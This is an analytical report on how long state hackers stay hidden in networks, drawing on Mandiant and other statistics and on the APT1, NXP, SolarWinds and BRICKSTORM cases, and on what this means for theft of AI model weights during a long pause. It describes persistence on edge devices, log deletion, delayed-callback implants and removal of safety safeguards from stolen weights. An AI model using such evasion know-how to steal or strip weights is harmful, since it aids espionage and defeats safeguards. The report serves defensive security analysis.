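# How long state hackers stay hidden in networks, and what that means for a long AI pause

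## What dwell time, model weights and an AI pause are

State hackers break into computer networks on behalf of a government, usually to copy information and sometimes to prepare sabotage. Some stay inside a network for more than a year before anyone notices. The companies that build the most capable AI models are natural targets because their most valuable asset is a set of files that a thief can copy. Many researchers, and more than a thousand employees of those companies, want AI developers to slow down or at least to have that option. But a company that stopped work would still hold its files, and a long pause could give an intruder already inside its network time to copy them.

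### Dwell time and the stages of an intrusion

Dwell time is the number of days between an intruder first getting into a network and being detected. Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that organisations call in after a break-in, publishes figures on it every year. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives an average of 393 days, or about 13 months, for cases involving BRICKSTORM, a program that keeps open a hidden way into a network. These cases are extreme. The median was 14 days across everything Mandiant investigated in 2025, and 122 days for espionage.

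Dwell time ends at detection. Defenders then need further days or weeks for eviction, which means removing the intruder and every means of return. Dwell time also doesn't show what the intruder did. Someone who stayed for 393 days may have copied everything in the first week, or nothing at all. For an AI developer, the time to theft therefore matters as much as dwell time. This is the number of days an intruder needs from first access to copy out the developer's model. Roughly, the theft succeeds if the time to theft is shorter than the dwell time plus the time to eviction.

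In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, the most common way into a network was a flaw in the victim's software (32%), followed by a phone call that tricked an employee into helping (11%). Entry gives the intruder a foothold, meaning limited access to the network, such as one employee's account or a single machine. The intruder then learns how the network fits together and takes over accounts with more rights, until they reach the machines that hold what they came for. Patient groups often do this with stolen accounts and the victim's own administrative tools instead of malware. Security specialists call this living off the land, and it is hard to spot because it resembles an administrator's ordinary work.

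Along the way the intruder sets up persistence, which is any means of keeping access through reboots, password changes and clean-ups. If the aim is theft, the last stage is exfiltration, which means copying data out of the victim's network. Real intrusions do not always follow this order. Many intruders set up persistence soon after entry, and some never exfiltrate anything important.

Many of the hackers who stay hidden longest do so on edge devices, which are equipment at the border of a network, such as firewalls, routers and VPN gateways (the machines through which staff connect from outside). These devices often cannot run security monitoring software. Mandiant links the rise in long stays during 2025 to intruders who set up lasting access on them. Some carried out nearly the whole intrusion from there and never touched the workstations and servers that defenders watch most closely.

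### Model weights

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. During training, a developer runs enormous amounts of data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the numbers until the model produces useful output. The numbers then stay fixed, and running the model means feeding an input through them. Training is the expensive part. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

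A thief who copies the weights skips all of that because, as RAND explains, they already contain the result of the computing power, data and improvements in method that went into training. The thief then needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the structure the weights fit into. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Developers find the architecture harder to protect than the weights, since it is a small amount of information that many engineers need to know, and a thief might be able to work it out from the weights.

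The stolen copy may also be more dangerous than the original. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, says that many of the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests are in its weights, so whoever holds the weights can remove those safeguards. It also warns that a rival state with stolen weights could wipe out years of technological advantage.

Theft of this kind leaves the developer's copy in place, and customers notice no change. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, wrote in an article on RAND's work that thieves could take weights and misuse them "without anyone being aware". The owner also cannot get stolen weights back. *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that when developers publish weights on purpose, nobody can recall the copies already downloaded. The same is true of a stolen copy on a foreign government's servers.

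Defenders can hope to notice the copying. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, and RAND considers that size an advantage for defenders, because moving so much data is easier to monitor or prevent than moving a few documents. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* already described the weights of Anthropic's model Claude as one terabyte-sized file when the company had roughly 300 employees.

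Weight theft is different from distillation, in which a rival sends a model large numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Townsend (2026) reported in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* that US security agencies accuse China-based AI companies of doing this to American models. Distillation produces an imitation and requires only the access that a customer has, so dwell time is irrelevant to it. But if a developer lets no outsider query a model, outsiders cannot distil it, and stealing the weights becomes more attractive.

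### Three things people call a pause

A pause here means a period in which a developer stops or delays training, releasing or using more capable models while still holding the ones it has. The word covers at least three different decisions, which leave the weights in different places.

A developer can delay the training of a new model, as Anthropic did in November 2026 for at least six weeks. In Fortune, Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) presented this as a pause on a release, though there was no finished model to release. Anthropic's chief executive would not call it a pause in AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the delay, Amodei (2026) describes stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". A training delay creates no new weights for anyone to steal, but it leaves existing ones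 in use. Anthropic's existing models stayed available to customers, as *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) pointed out, and its research continued.

A developer can also finish a model and withhold it from release. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that in June 2026 OpenAI restricted the release of a new model at the Trump administration's request, and that hours later Anthropic announced that the government had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model. The weights of a withheld model already exist and may be the most valuable the company has. They are also likely to be in daily internal use, because the developer's own researchers want the best model available. Amodei proposes that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model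 to improve future ones, and Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, expects even the 14-day wait to slow progress somewhat if Anthropic keeps to it, which would be unlikely if companies normally left withheld models unused.

The most ambitious proposal is a halt lasting years, agreed between companies or states. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft agreement for such a halt, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that regards AI far more capable than humans as a threat to human survival. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitors those between 10^22 and 10^24, potentially for decades. The AI Futures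 Project, the research group to which Lifland belongs, wants to delay AI far more capable than humans to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, is more cautious. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down, and they mention developing security measures as one use for the time.

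Under the agreed halt that Scher and colleagues propose, existing models stay in use, and the ban covers new training and research towards more capable systems. The agreement would put weights into storage only if someone had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe merely by running, since it would then have to restrict running that model as well. They discuss this case as a reason to stop early. A developer might also shelve a withheld model on its own initiative. In either case, the stored weights would probably be the ones a foreign state most wanted.

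Weights are easier to protect in storage than in use. RAND notes that a model in commercial service has to be reachable online almost all the time, which limits how far a developer can isolate it. A model that nobody is allowed to run doesn't have to be reachable. A thief might have years to try to steal dormant weights, but these are also the easiest weights to lock away, and a developer that failed to do so would waste the main security benefit of not using them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) accordingly lists the protection of weights among the requirements for a halt.

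### The argument in premises

The worry about a long pause rests on four premises:

1. State intruders often stay hidden in networks for months or years.
2. Some may already be inside the networks of AI developers.
3. Stealing model weights takes time, even for an intruder who is already inside.
4. A long pause supplies that time, and the weights stay worth stealing throughout.

If all four hold, a long pause makes it more likely that a state ends up with the weights.

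The first premise has the best evidence, which consists of investigators' statistics and detailed histories of particular campaigns. But both cover only the intruders that somebody eventually found.

The public evidence for the second premise is indirect. Mandiant investigated more intrusions in the high-tech sector in 2025 than in any other. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026) reported a December 2026 finding that neither company has sufficient protection against state-backed attackers, and Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, described how the companies recruit people with inside knowledge of that threat. This evidence makes an intrusion plausible but doesn't show that one has happened. *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of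 model weights as of December 2025. (RAND counts one or arguably two leaks of leading models, one from Meta and one from the French company Mistral.) The lack of confirmed thefts is only mild reassurance, because a successful theft might leave little trace.

No public case includes a measured time to theft, so the third premise depends on estimates from the size of the weights and the barriers around them, and on comparison with thefts of other kinds of data. If a capable intruder needs only a few days, the theft will be over before the length of a pause makes any difference. If the intruder needs many months, a six-week pause adds little to the danger, but a ten-year pause could add a great deal.

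The fourth premise depends on who else is pausing. In a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei says US companies rarely lead Chinese models by more than 6 to 12 months. Scher and colleagues think a Chinese company might catch up around six months into a pause by the United States alone. After a year or so of a one-sided pause, then, a Chinese thief would be stealing something that China could probably build. Under a worldwide halt, nobody would build anything better, and the weights could keep their value for as long as the halt lasted. A developer that never pauses also has intruders to fear, and it keeps producing newer weights for them to take. A pause therefore adds to the danger only to the extent that it gives intruders a better chance than they would have without it, after allowing for whatever the defenders do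 in the same months.

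## What incident investigators' figures show, and what they miss

Most public knowledge about dwell time comes from companies that investigate break-ins. A few publish annual statistics on their cases, and Mandiant's series goes back to 2011. These statistics cover only detected intruders, whereas an AI developer at the start of a pause would worry about those still hidden. Simple arithmetic gives an idea of how different the two groups can be.

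### Mandiant's cases in 2025

The full edition of the report, Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), draws on more than 500,000 hours of work on targeted attacks during 2025. Investigators count from the earliest sign of the intruder they can find. The headline figure is the median, so half the cases were shorter and half longer. This suits the data because a few multi-year cases would pull an average far upwards.

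The 14-day median for all cases was up from 11 in 2024. North Korean IT workers, who get hired under false or stolen identities and earn money for the regime, had the same 122-day median as spies. Several stayed for more than a year. They don't have to break in, since the employer gives them an account.

The 122-day median for espionage is probably based on few cases. If the smallest percentages in Mandiant's tables (0.2%) each stand for a single investigation, the whole sample is between 400 and 670 investigations. Of the 288 hacker groups Mandiant came across in that work, 16%, or about 46, were espionage groups. If there were 50 espionage cases, chance alone could move the median by nearly 50 days in either direction, so it is safer to read 122 days as "a few months".

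Victims' own staff were the first to notice in 52% of cases. Outsiders such as police or security companies alerted the victim in 34%, and in the remaining 14% the attackers announced themselves, usually with a ransom note. The median time to discovery was 9 days when the victim noticed, 25 days when an outsider did (26 in one of the charts) and 7 days when the attacker did. Good security teams probably explain some of the gap between 9 and 25 days. But outsiders would find more of the slow cases even if all security teams were equally good, because a victim that misses an intruder in the first weeks leaves the case for an outsider to discover later.

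The spread matters more than the median. In 2025, 41.5% of cases came to light within a week, another 20.1% within a month, and 26.7% after one to six months. The remaining 11.6% lasted longer than six months, and about half of those lasted longer than a year.

This long tail shrank slightly in 2025, from 13.4% to 11.6%, even though the median rose. The rise came from cases lasting between a week and six months. Google's explanations for the rise differ a little. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, the blog post that launched the report, thinks intruders have probably become better at evading defences. The report points to the number of espionage and IT-worker cases, which would raise the median even if no intruder had improved. The numbers fit the report's explanation well, since espionage groups made up 8% of the groups in the 2024 data, according to Google Cloud, and their share then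 doubled.

### The fall since 2011, and how much of it is ransomware

The yearly medians below, in days, come from Mandiant. The last column adds up Mandiant's two longest bands. The 2020 row covers October 2019 to September 2020.

| Year | All cases | Victim noticed first | Outsider noticed first | Share longer than a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | – | – | – |
| 2012 | 243 | – | – | – |
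| 2013 | 229 | – | – | – |
| 2014 | 205 | – | – | – |
| 2015 | 146 | 56 | 320 | – |
| 2016 | 99 | 80 | 107 | – |
| 2017 | 101 | 57.5 | 186 | – |
| 2018 | 78 | 50.5 | 184 | 19.0% |
| 2019 | 56 | 30 | 141 | 20.8% |
| 2020 | 24 | 12 | 73 | 14.2% |
| 2021 | 21 | 18 | 28 | 8.1% |
| 2022 | 16 | 13 | 19 | 11.0% |
| 2023 | 10 | 9 | 13 | 6.2% |
| 2024 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 14 | 9 | 25 | 6.0% |

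Part of the fall in dwell time from 416 days to 10 reflects a change in the attackers rather than better defense. Ransomware gangs encrypt a victim's files and demand payment, so they have to reveal themselves, usually within days. When a ransom note exposes an intrusion, the dwell time measures how long the criminals chose to wait and is weak evidence of how well the victim can detect intruders.

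The effect was largest in 2020, when the overall median fell from 56 days to 24. SecurityWeek's *Breaches Detected Faster, But Ransomware Surge a Major Factor* reported that ransomware grew from 14% to 25% of Mandiant's cases that year. The median was 5 days for ransomware and 45 days for everything else, so without ransomware the 2020 figure would have been nearly twice as high, though still lower than the 2019 figure for all cases. Steven Stone, then a senior director at Mandiant, said in Urgent Communications' *Global dwell time drops as ransomware attacks accelerate* that half the dwell time had gone away in a year. A year later he was more cautious, suggesting in the same outlet's *Most initial infections in cyberattacks come via exploits, supply-chain compromises* that victims may notice ransomware quickly only because it activates. The median for other intrusions was 36 days that year.

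Ransomware also contributed to the record low of 2023. Google Cloud's *Mandiant's M-Trends Report Reveals New Insights from Frontline Cyber Investigations* (2024) says the figure fell from 16 days to 10 because ransomware rose from 18% of cases to 23%, but it also calls the drop a significant improvement in global security.

But ransomware can't account for most of the long decline. By 2019 the median had already fallen from 416 days to 56, and only 14% of that year's cases involved ransomware. Even if those were the shortest cases, removing them would move the median to the 57th percentile of all cases, which lies somewhere between one and six months, still far below 416 days.

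Ransomware made up almost the same share of cases in 2019 (14%) and 2025 (13%), but the median fell from 56 days to 14, and the share of cases lasting more than a year fell from about 21% to 6%. Among the 2025 cases that didn't involve ransomware, 59% were discovered within 30 days, so their median was also under a month. Something other than ransomware shortened these intrusions, probably better detection. However, the non-ransomware cases include criminals who steal data and threaten to publish it. They announce themselves too, which may explain some of the drop.

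None of this shows that state hackers now leave or get caught sooner. The series pools spies with criminals, so the median could fall because criminals are found much sooner, even if spies are not. Even the lowest medians leave a capable intruder enough time to reach an objective. According to Google Cloud, Mandiant's red teams, specialists whom clients hire to play the intruder, need five to seven days on average. SecurityWeek concluded from the 10-day median of 2023 that attackers would still often succeed before anyone detected them.

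### Why other firms' figures differ

Sophos, a British security company, reports much shorter stays, with a median of three days in its latest dataset, according to BriefGlance's *Identity Attacks Surge as Ransomware Groups Proliferate*. ITECS's *Sophos Active Adversary Report 2026* describes a sample of 661 cases across 70 countries from November 2024 to October 2025, and warns against treating it as a census of breaches.

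The gap exists mainly because the two firms have different clients. Mandiant's figures come from organisations that called for help after a break-in. Sophos combines such emergencies with cases from customers whose networks it already monitors, where it often catches intruders early. SecurityBrief UK reported that the median fell from four days to two when Sophos first added the monitored customers. Intruders' behaviour hadn't changed nearly that much. BriefGlance describes the later median of three days as a decline, which makes sense only if the comparison uses a different mix of cases from the one that produced the two-day median.

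How long intruders stay hidden varies with the size of the victim. For 2021, Sophos found a median of 15 days overall but about 51 days at customers with 250 employees or fewer. It blamed the rise in the overall median, from 11 days in 2020, on criminals who break in, wait quietly and sell the access to others.

The best-known recent figure from Unit 42, the investigations team of the American company Palo Alto Networks, is 72 minutes. AlgeriaTech's *The 72-Minute Number, In Context* explains that this is the time from first access to the first serious effect, such as the removal of data, in the fastest cases only. It is therefore closer to a measure of time to theft than of dwell time.

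A two- or three-day median from a sample full of ransomware cases and monitored customers is therefore almost irrelevant to state espionage. Mandiant's 122-day median is the closest published figure, and the rest of this section tests how reliable it is. The three worked examples below use invented inputs apart from that median, so they show the direction and rough size of each distortion but do not estimate the true values.

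### Intrusions that nobody finds

An intrusion that nobody detects has no measured dwell time and doesn't appear in any dataset. These missing cases are unlikely to resemble the recorded ones, because an intruder who is still hidden after two years has probably been more careful than one caught in a week.

Suppose investigators eventually found 60 of 90 espionage intrusions, and the 30 that nobody ever found all stayed hidden longer than any of those 60. The median time hidden for all 90 is then the 45th shortest, which is the 75th percentile of the 60 that investigators found.

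If stays follow an exponential pattern, an intruder faces the same small chance of detection every day, however long they have been inside. With a median of 122 days, half of the intruders are still hidden after 122 days and a quarter after 244, which makes 244 days the 75th percentile. A third of cases going undetected is therefore enough to double the median to 244 days.

The result depends heavily on the share that nobody finds:

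| Share of espionage intrusions never found | Median over all intrusions |
|---|---|
| None | 122 days |
| 10% | 143 days |
| 20% | 173 days |
| One third | 244 days |
| 40% | 315 days |
| Half or more | No finite median |

Nobody knows which row is right. Two findings offer hints, though neither gives a percentage. In Mandiant's 2025 data, 34% of victims learned of the intrusion only because an outsider told them, and some of those intrusions would presumably still be running if no outsider had noticed. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group, kept access to some American networks for at least five years before US agencies exposed it.

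The exponential pattern may also underestimate how long spies stay hidden. Across all of Mandiant's cases, 6% lasted more than a year, whereas an exponential pattern with a median of 14 days would produce practically none. Much of that gap comes from pooling spies with criminals. But if espionage stays are similarly skewed, with many fairly short cases and a few very long ones, the 75th percentile would be higher than 244 days.

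### Start dates that nobody can recover

Investigators can measure an intruder's stay only from the earliest surviving trace. What they can measure therefore depends on how long the organisation keeps its logs, the records that would show when and how the intruder got in. Mandiant says many organisations keep logs for only 90 days to save money, and some for 360. Security monitoring software on individual computers often keeps its alerts for 180 days or more, but typically keeps the detailed record of activity for just 7 to 30 days.

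Mandiant's example is BRICKSTORM, a campaign in which intruders went undetected for an average of 393 days. Even 360 days of logs would not reach back to the start of an average BRICKSTORM case. Kutscher writes that with the usual 90 days of logs, a victim cannot see how the intruder got in or how far the intrusion went. The 393-day figure is a mean for one campaign, so it should not be compared directly with the 122-day median. If the lengths of stay followed an exponential distribution, a median of 122 days would correspond to a mean of 176.

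Some intruders also destroy evidence. Mandiant describes a suspected state group that deleted login records, falsified the dates on files, and stayed undetected for several years, partly because its victims kept limited logs.

If a 300-day intrusion leaves only 90 days of traces, investigators may record it as a 90-day intrusion. They often get past this limit by other means, or they couldn't have dated 11.6% of all cases to more than six months before detection. But missing traces lower the 122-day espionage median only when they make a longer intrusion appear shorter than 122 days. Logs kept for 90 days, the most common retention period, can therefore make the median too low, but logs kept for 360 days cannot.

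This problem may be growing. BriefGlance reports that, in Sophos's cases, missing logs caused by retention limits doubled in a year.

### Growth in the number of intrusions

A rising number of intrusions makes stays look shorter than they are. Of the intrusions discovered in December 2025, those that lasted ten days began that month or just before it, while those that lasted two years began in December 2023. If the number of new intrusions doubles every year, only a quarter as many began in December 2023 as two years later. The investigators' sample for December 2025 therefore contains too large a share of short intrusions, even if they find every intrusion in the end.

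With an exponential pattern the correction has a simple form. If the true mean stay is T days and the number of new intrusions grows at a continuous rate g per day, then the mean that investigators observe is

1 / (1/T + g).

Suppose the true mean is 393 days, a number borrowed from BRICKSTORM only for illustration, and new intrusions double every year, so g is ln 2 / 365. The observed mean is then 1 / (1/393 + ln 2 / 365), or about 225 days. Investigators would understate the true mean by more than 40% even if they made no mistakes.

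Growth of that order is at least compatible with Mandiant's figures. The share of espionage groups among those it encountered doubled from 8% in 2024 to 16% in 2025, while the total number of groups fell only slightly. But this is one year's change in the number of groups, not intrusions, and part of it could come from investigators getting better at finding spies. If the number of intrusions were steady, the distortion from growth would disappear, and if it were falling, the observed mean would be too high.

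Better detection can also push the observed figure up. When investigators publish the signs of a long-running campaign, many organisations immediately look for them, and some find intruders who got in a year or two earlier. These long stays count in the statistics for the year of discovery, so measured dwell time can rise even as detection improves. This may partly explain the 2025 figure. A rise or fall of a few days in the median from one year to the next is therefore hard to interpret.

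### Whose intrusions these are

Mandiant's figures cover only its own clients. Unit 42 (2026) acknowledges a similar limit in its data, since each of its more than 750 cases had escalated until the client's security team asked for outside help. A company whose own staff catch an intruder in the first hour has no reason to ask. So the samples leave out many very short intrusions as well as the ones that nobody ever finds.

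The two omissions bias the median in opposite directions. In the example with 90 espionage intrusions, if in-house teams had also dealt with 30 more within a day and told nobody, 30 cases would be missing at each end and the median would be back at 122 days. The figure of 244 days is right only if quick, unreported catches of state hackers are rare.

Regional medians can change sharply from year to year because they are based on smaller samples. Mandiant's median for Asia and the Pacific rose from 6 days in 2024 to 15 in 2025, while its median for Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 27 to 20. The 2025 percentages for Asia and the Pacific are consistent with a sample of only 51 cases, so a few long espionage cases could account for much of the increase there.

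An AI developer might well find intruders sooner than Mandiant's typical client, because it has more money, a large technical staff and a strong reason to monitor its own network. The Sophos data suggest that these advantages make a large difference, given the gap between small firms and the rest and the effect of adding monitored customers. Internal detection has also improved, with victims noticing the intrusion first in 52% of Mandiant's 2025 cases, up from 43% in 2024.

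That last improvement deserves some caution. The share rose from 6% in 2011 to 62% in 2017, then fell to 37% in 2022. The 2025 figure is a recovery, but it is still below the 2017 level. It also covers all kinds of intruder, and the ones most likely to go after model weights are better than average at staying hidden. Mandiant's largest group of clients, high-tech companies, presumably already had above-average security teams. A developer has good grounds to expect to detect an average spy in less than 122 days, but the published figures give it no basis for estimating how long the best spies would stay hidden.

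### Who is inside on the first day of a pause

When a developer announces a pause and its security chief asks whether anyone is already inside the network, Mandiant's median is the wrong guide, even if it contains no errors. It measures how long intrusions had lasted when they ended, but the security chief wants to know about intrusions under way on a particular day. Long intrusions are far more likely than short ones to be under way on any given day.

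Suppose an industry suffers 1,000 intrusions a year, and the intruder stays 10 days in 900 of them and 400 days in the other 100. On an average day, about 25 of the short intrusions are under way (900 × 10 / 365) and about 110 of the long ones (100 × 400 / 365). Long stays are therefore 10% of the intrusions that begin but 82% of those in progress. An investigator would correctly report a median stay of 10 days, but most of the intruders in the industry's networks on an average day would stay for more than a year.

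A rough version of the same calculation uses Mandiant's real distribution for 2025. It assumes a steady flow of new intrusions and gives each case the middle value of its band, except that cases in the one-to-five-year band count as two years and those in the top band as five. On these assumptions, the 11.6% of cases that lasted more than six months account for about 64% of the intrusions under way on a typical day. The share would still be 38% if every long case lasted the minimum its band allows and every shorter case the maximum.

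Although the median stay is two weeks, the developer can't expect everyone inside its network on the first day of a pause to be found within two weeks, because the intruders who would be found that quickly are a minority of those present. In the invented industry, a long-stay intruder who is inside on the first day has been there for 200 days on average and will stay for another 200. If detection carried on as usual, about nine in ten of these long-stay intruders would still be hidden at the end of a six-week pause.

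Intruders who stay 400 days are equally likely to be at any point in their stay when the pause begins, so fewer than a quarter of them would have entered within the previous 90 days. A developer that keeps logs for 90 days would have no record of how most of them got in, and a search that started from recent entries would miss those intruders.

Whether anyone is inside depends on how often intruders get in, so the example does not show that someone is. A developer that had one intrusion a year, with the same mix of short and long stays, would have an intruder in its network on roughly one day in eight. If the pause began on such a day, the odds would be about four to one that the intruder was a long-stay one. The odds would be the same on any other day when an intruder was present, with or without a pause.

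Better detection reduces the number of long-stay intrusions under way only if it shortens the long stays. If defenders caught ordinary intruders in 2 days instead of 10, the published median would drop by 80%, but there would still be 110 long-stay intrusions under way. If they instead cut the long stays from 400 days to 100, that number would fall to about 27 and the median would not change.

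## Campaigns that stayed hidden while stealing data

The long-stay intruders who matter most to an AI developer are a small minority in the yearly statistics, which count the days they stayed but not what they did inside. Case histories provide some of that detail. In the campaigns below, hackers whom investigators link to a government typically spent a year or more in companies' networks. They copied technical secrets, mostly chip designs and source code (the text programmers write to create software). These thefts are the closest public parallels to a theft of model weights.

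### APT1

In February 2013 Mandiant published a report on a hacking group it called APT1 and traced to the Chinese military. The group kept access to its victims' networks for an average of 356 days. In the longest case, it kept access for 1,764 days, or nearly five years. It copied 6.5 terabytes of data from one victim within ten months.

The size of that theft matters because the weights of a leading model also take up terabytes. More than a decade ago, a state group could already move that much data out of a company before anyone stopped it. The group took an average of a terabyte every six or seven weeks, but it may have been capable of much more, since it may have copied most of the data in a few weeks or gone back for new files as employees created them.

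### NXP

NXP is a Dutch company that designs chips for cars, phones and travel cards. According to an investigation by the Dutch newspaper NRC, retold in Techzine's *What made NXP so valuable to Chinese hackers?*, hackers had access to NXP's network from October 2017 until early 2020. Researchers call the group Chimera, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Dutch chipmaker NXP* (2023) lists China as the suspected sponsor. Shilov's *Chinese hackers steal chip designs from major Dutch semiconductor company* explains that, to get in, the hackers started with login details leaked from sites such as LinkedIn and Facebook, then guessed passwords until some worked.

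After that they came back every few weeks. They took chip designs and employees' emails, and moved the data out through ordinary cloud storage services. Duo's *Attackers Eyeing Cloud Platforms* describes how the group operated at several victims, including a European chip company. The hackers installed software on servers with useful information, left it there for months or years, and gradually copied the data out. Christo Butcher of Fox-IT, the Dutch security firm that investigated the group, told Duo that the hackers evidently meant to stay unnoticed and keep copying data for as long as they could.

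NXP discovered the break-in because the same group had also attacked an airline. In September 2019 the hackers got into Transavia's reservation systems, and Fox-IT's investigators noticed connections coming from NXP's internet addresses, van Gerven reports in *Chinese hackers siphoned data from NXP’s network for two years*. NXP found out in January 2020, about 27 months after the break-in began. If the hackers had left the airline alone, they might have stayed in NXP's network for much longer.

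The public still doesn't know what NXP lost. In its 2019 annual report, which came out weeks after the discovery, NXP said it was still evaluating how much data was involved and what type. In November 2023, NRC reported that the hackers had taken large amounts of sensitive data, but it couldn't say which designs or software. NXP confirmed that intellectual property had been stolen and said it had suffered no material damage. The company may know more than it has published, and Techzine points out that bad news could have hurt its share price.

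This delay also makes the lack of confirmed weight thefts weaker evidence that none have happened. Nearly four years passed between NXP's discovery and the first detailed public account. If a developer had discovered a theft of its weights in January 2024, the same delay would mean the public learned of it in late 2027.

Fox-IT encountered the group repeatedly between October 2019 and April 2020. SC Media's *Hackers hijacked cloud accounts of high-tech and aviation firms* gives three years as the longest stay, which Butcher contrasts with the weeks or months his firm usually sees. He advises organisations to keep detailed records for as long as they can, so investigators can later work out what happened and when.

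NXP was one of several chip companies the group targeted. *Operation Chimera* (Chen, 2020) describes investigations of about 30,000 computers at three or more leading chip vendors in 2018 and 2019. The hackers sought documents, source code and development kits for chip projects, and they also targeted the vendors' subsidiaries and competitors. Chen calls this an attack on the whole industry. The same approach would suit a state that wanted a leading AI model. If several developers had models of similar strength, the state could try to hack all of those developers and would need to succeed only once.

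### SolarWinds

SolarWinds, an American company, sells Orion, a program with which organisations monitor their own networks. Hackers broke into the company to reach its customers. They hid a back door, which investigators later named SUNBURST, in official Orion updates, and the customers installed it themselves. US officials link the attack to the Russian government, which denies any involvement. The dates come from SolarWinds, Cybersecurity Dive and The Record's *SolarWinds says fewer than 100 customers were impacted by supply chain attack*:

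| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2019 or earlier | The intruders explore SolarWinds' network and email |
| 4 September 2019 | Earliest access in the company's first reconstruction |
| October 2019 | The intruders test whether they can slip code into Orion |
| 20 February 2020 | They start to insert the back door into new versions |
| March 2020 | The attack on customers begins |
| June 2020 | The intruders remove their code from SolarWinds' systems |
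| 12 December 2020 | SolarWinds learns of the attack |

The first two rows differ because SolarWinds revised its date for the break-in. It originally traced the break-in to autumn 2019, which would mean that the intruders stayed hidden for 465 days and got from entry to the October test in a month or two. After five months of work on terabytes of data, described in *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, the company had found older traces of the intruders moving around its network at least nine months before the test. Its chief executive, Sudhakar Ramakrishna, dated their earliest reconnaissance to January 2019, as SecurityWeek reported. By that date, they stayed hidden for about 700 days and spent most of a year preparing for the test.

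Even after the attack was reconstructed, SolarWinds says it doesn't know precisely when or how the hackers got in. It says they may have exploited an unknown flaw in another company's product, guessed a password, or tricked an employee with a message.

Ramakrishna (2021) told the US Senate that the reconnaissance had gone on for months and that the hackers seemed to be aiming to tamper with Orion's updates. They did this during the build, the step that turns source code into a finished program. They left the stored source code unchanged, so a programmer who reread it would have found nothing wrong. SolarWinds investigated weaknesses in Orion during 2020 without recognising the back door.

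FireEye, the security firm that then owned Mandiant, exposed the campaign in December 2020. FireEye was itself a victim, according to TechTarget. Its announcement, which Google Cloud still hosts, gave other organisations signs to look for in their networks.

The hackers used the back door against only a small fraction of the organisations that installed it. Stubbs and Satter reported for Reuters that fewer than 18,000 customers had downloaded the altered update. SolarWinds later estimated that the hackers had used it to break into fewer than 100 of them. If the true numbers are close to those limits, the hackers broke into about one customer in 180. SecurityWeek cites a US government count of roughly 100 companies and nine federal agencies. The two counts may not cover the same victims, because the hackers may have had other ways in. CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government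 Agencies*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, mentions similar incidents at organisations that did not use Orion.

The hackers had a possible foothold in thousands of networks but left most of them alone. They probably lacked the staff to exploit them all, and each further intrusion would have increased the risk of discovery. This selectiveness is unlikely to protect an AI developer, which would probably be near the top of a foreign intelligence service's list of targets.

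The thefts included technical secrets. SolarWinds believes that files the intruders created and moved contained source code for Orion and other products. At Microsoft, the hackers used an internal account to view source code. CISA expected that removing the hackers from victims' networks would be "highly complex and challenging", partly because it thought they had other ways in that nobody had found.

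### BRICKSTORM

*Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) reports that intruders stayed an average of 393 days in BRICKSTORM cases. It describes intrusions that Mandiant had investigated since March 2025, most of them at American law firms, software providers, outsourcing companies and technology firms. It attributes the campaign to UNC5221, a group that Mandiant connects with China, and to closely related groups. Mandiant has observed UNC5221 since 2023, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

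APT1's average stay, 12 years earlier, was almost as long, although the median stay across all of Mandiant's cases has since fallen by more than 90%. The comparison is loose because the groups and victims were different, but it gives no reason to think that the most patient state hackers are detected sooner than they used to be.

The hackers put BRICKSTORM on edge devices and other unmonitored appliances, such as storage systems. Many organisations have no complete list of these devices. The hackers usually worked through one appliance and kept two or more others in reserve, so a defender who found and cleaned the first had not removed them from the network.

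They collected passwords from these machines and moved further into the network. In multiple cases they used valid accounts to log in to a company's internal code store and download whole repositories of source code. They also read the email of developers, system administrators and people whose work related to China's economic interests. A download from a valid account is hard to distinguish from a programmer's ordinary work, although a download of several terabytes would be more conspicuous.

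Mandiant often couldn't establish how the hackers had got in, because the logs had expired. The hackers also used scripts designed to obscure their entry. In several cases someone had already removed BRICKSTORM from the victim's machines, and investigators found it only by examining old backups.

The hackers installed one copy of the program on an internal server after the victim had begun its investigation, and set it not to contact them until a date months later. Yoder and colleagues conclude that the hackers were watching the victim's response and adapting to it. A search for suspicious outgoing connections before that date would not have found this copy. If the victim had then declared its network clean, the hackers could have returned once the investigators had left.

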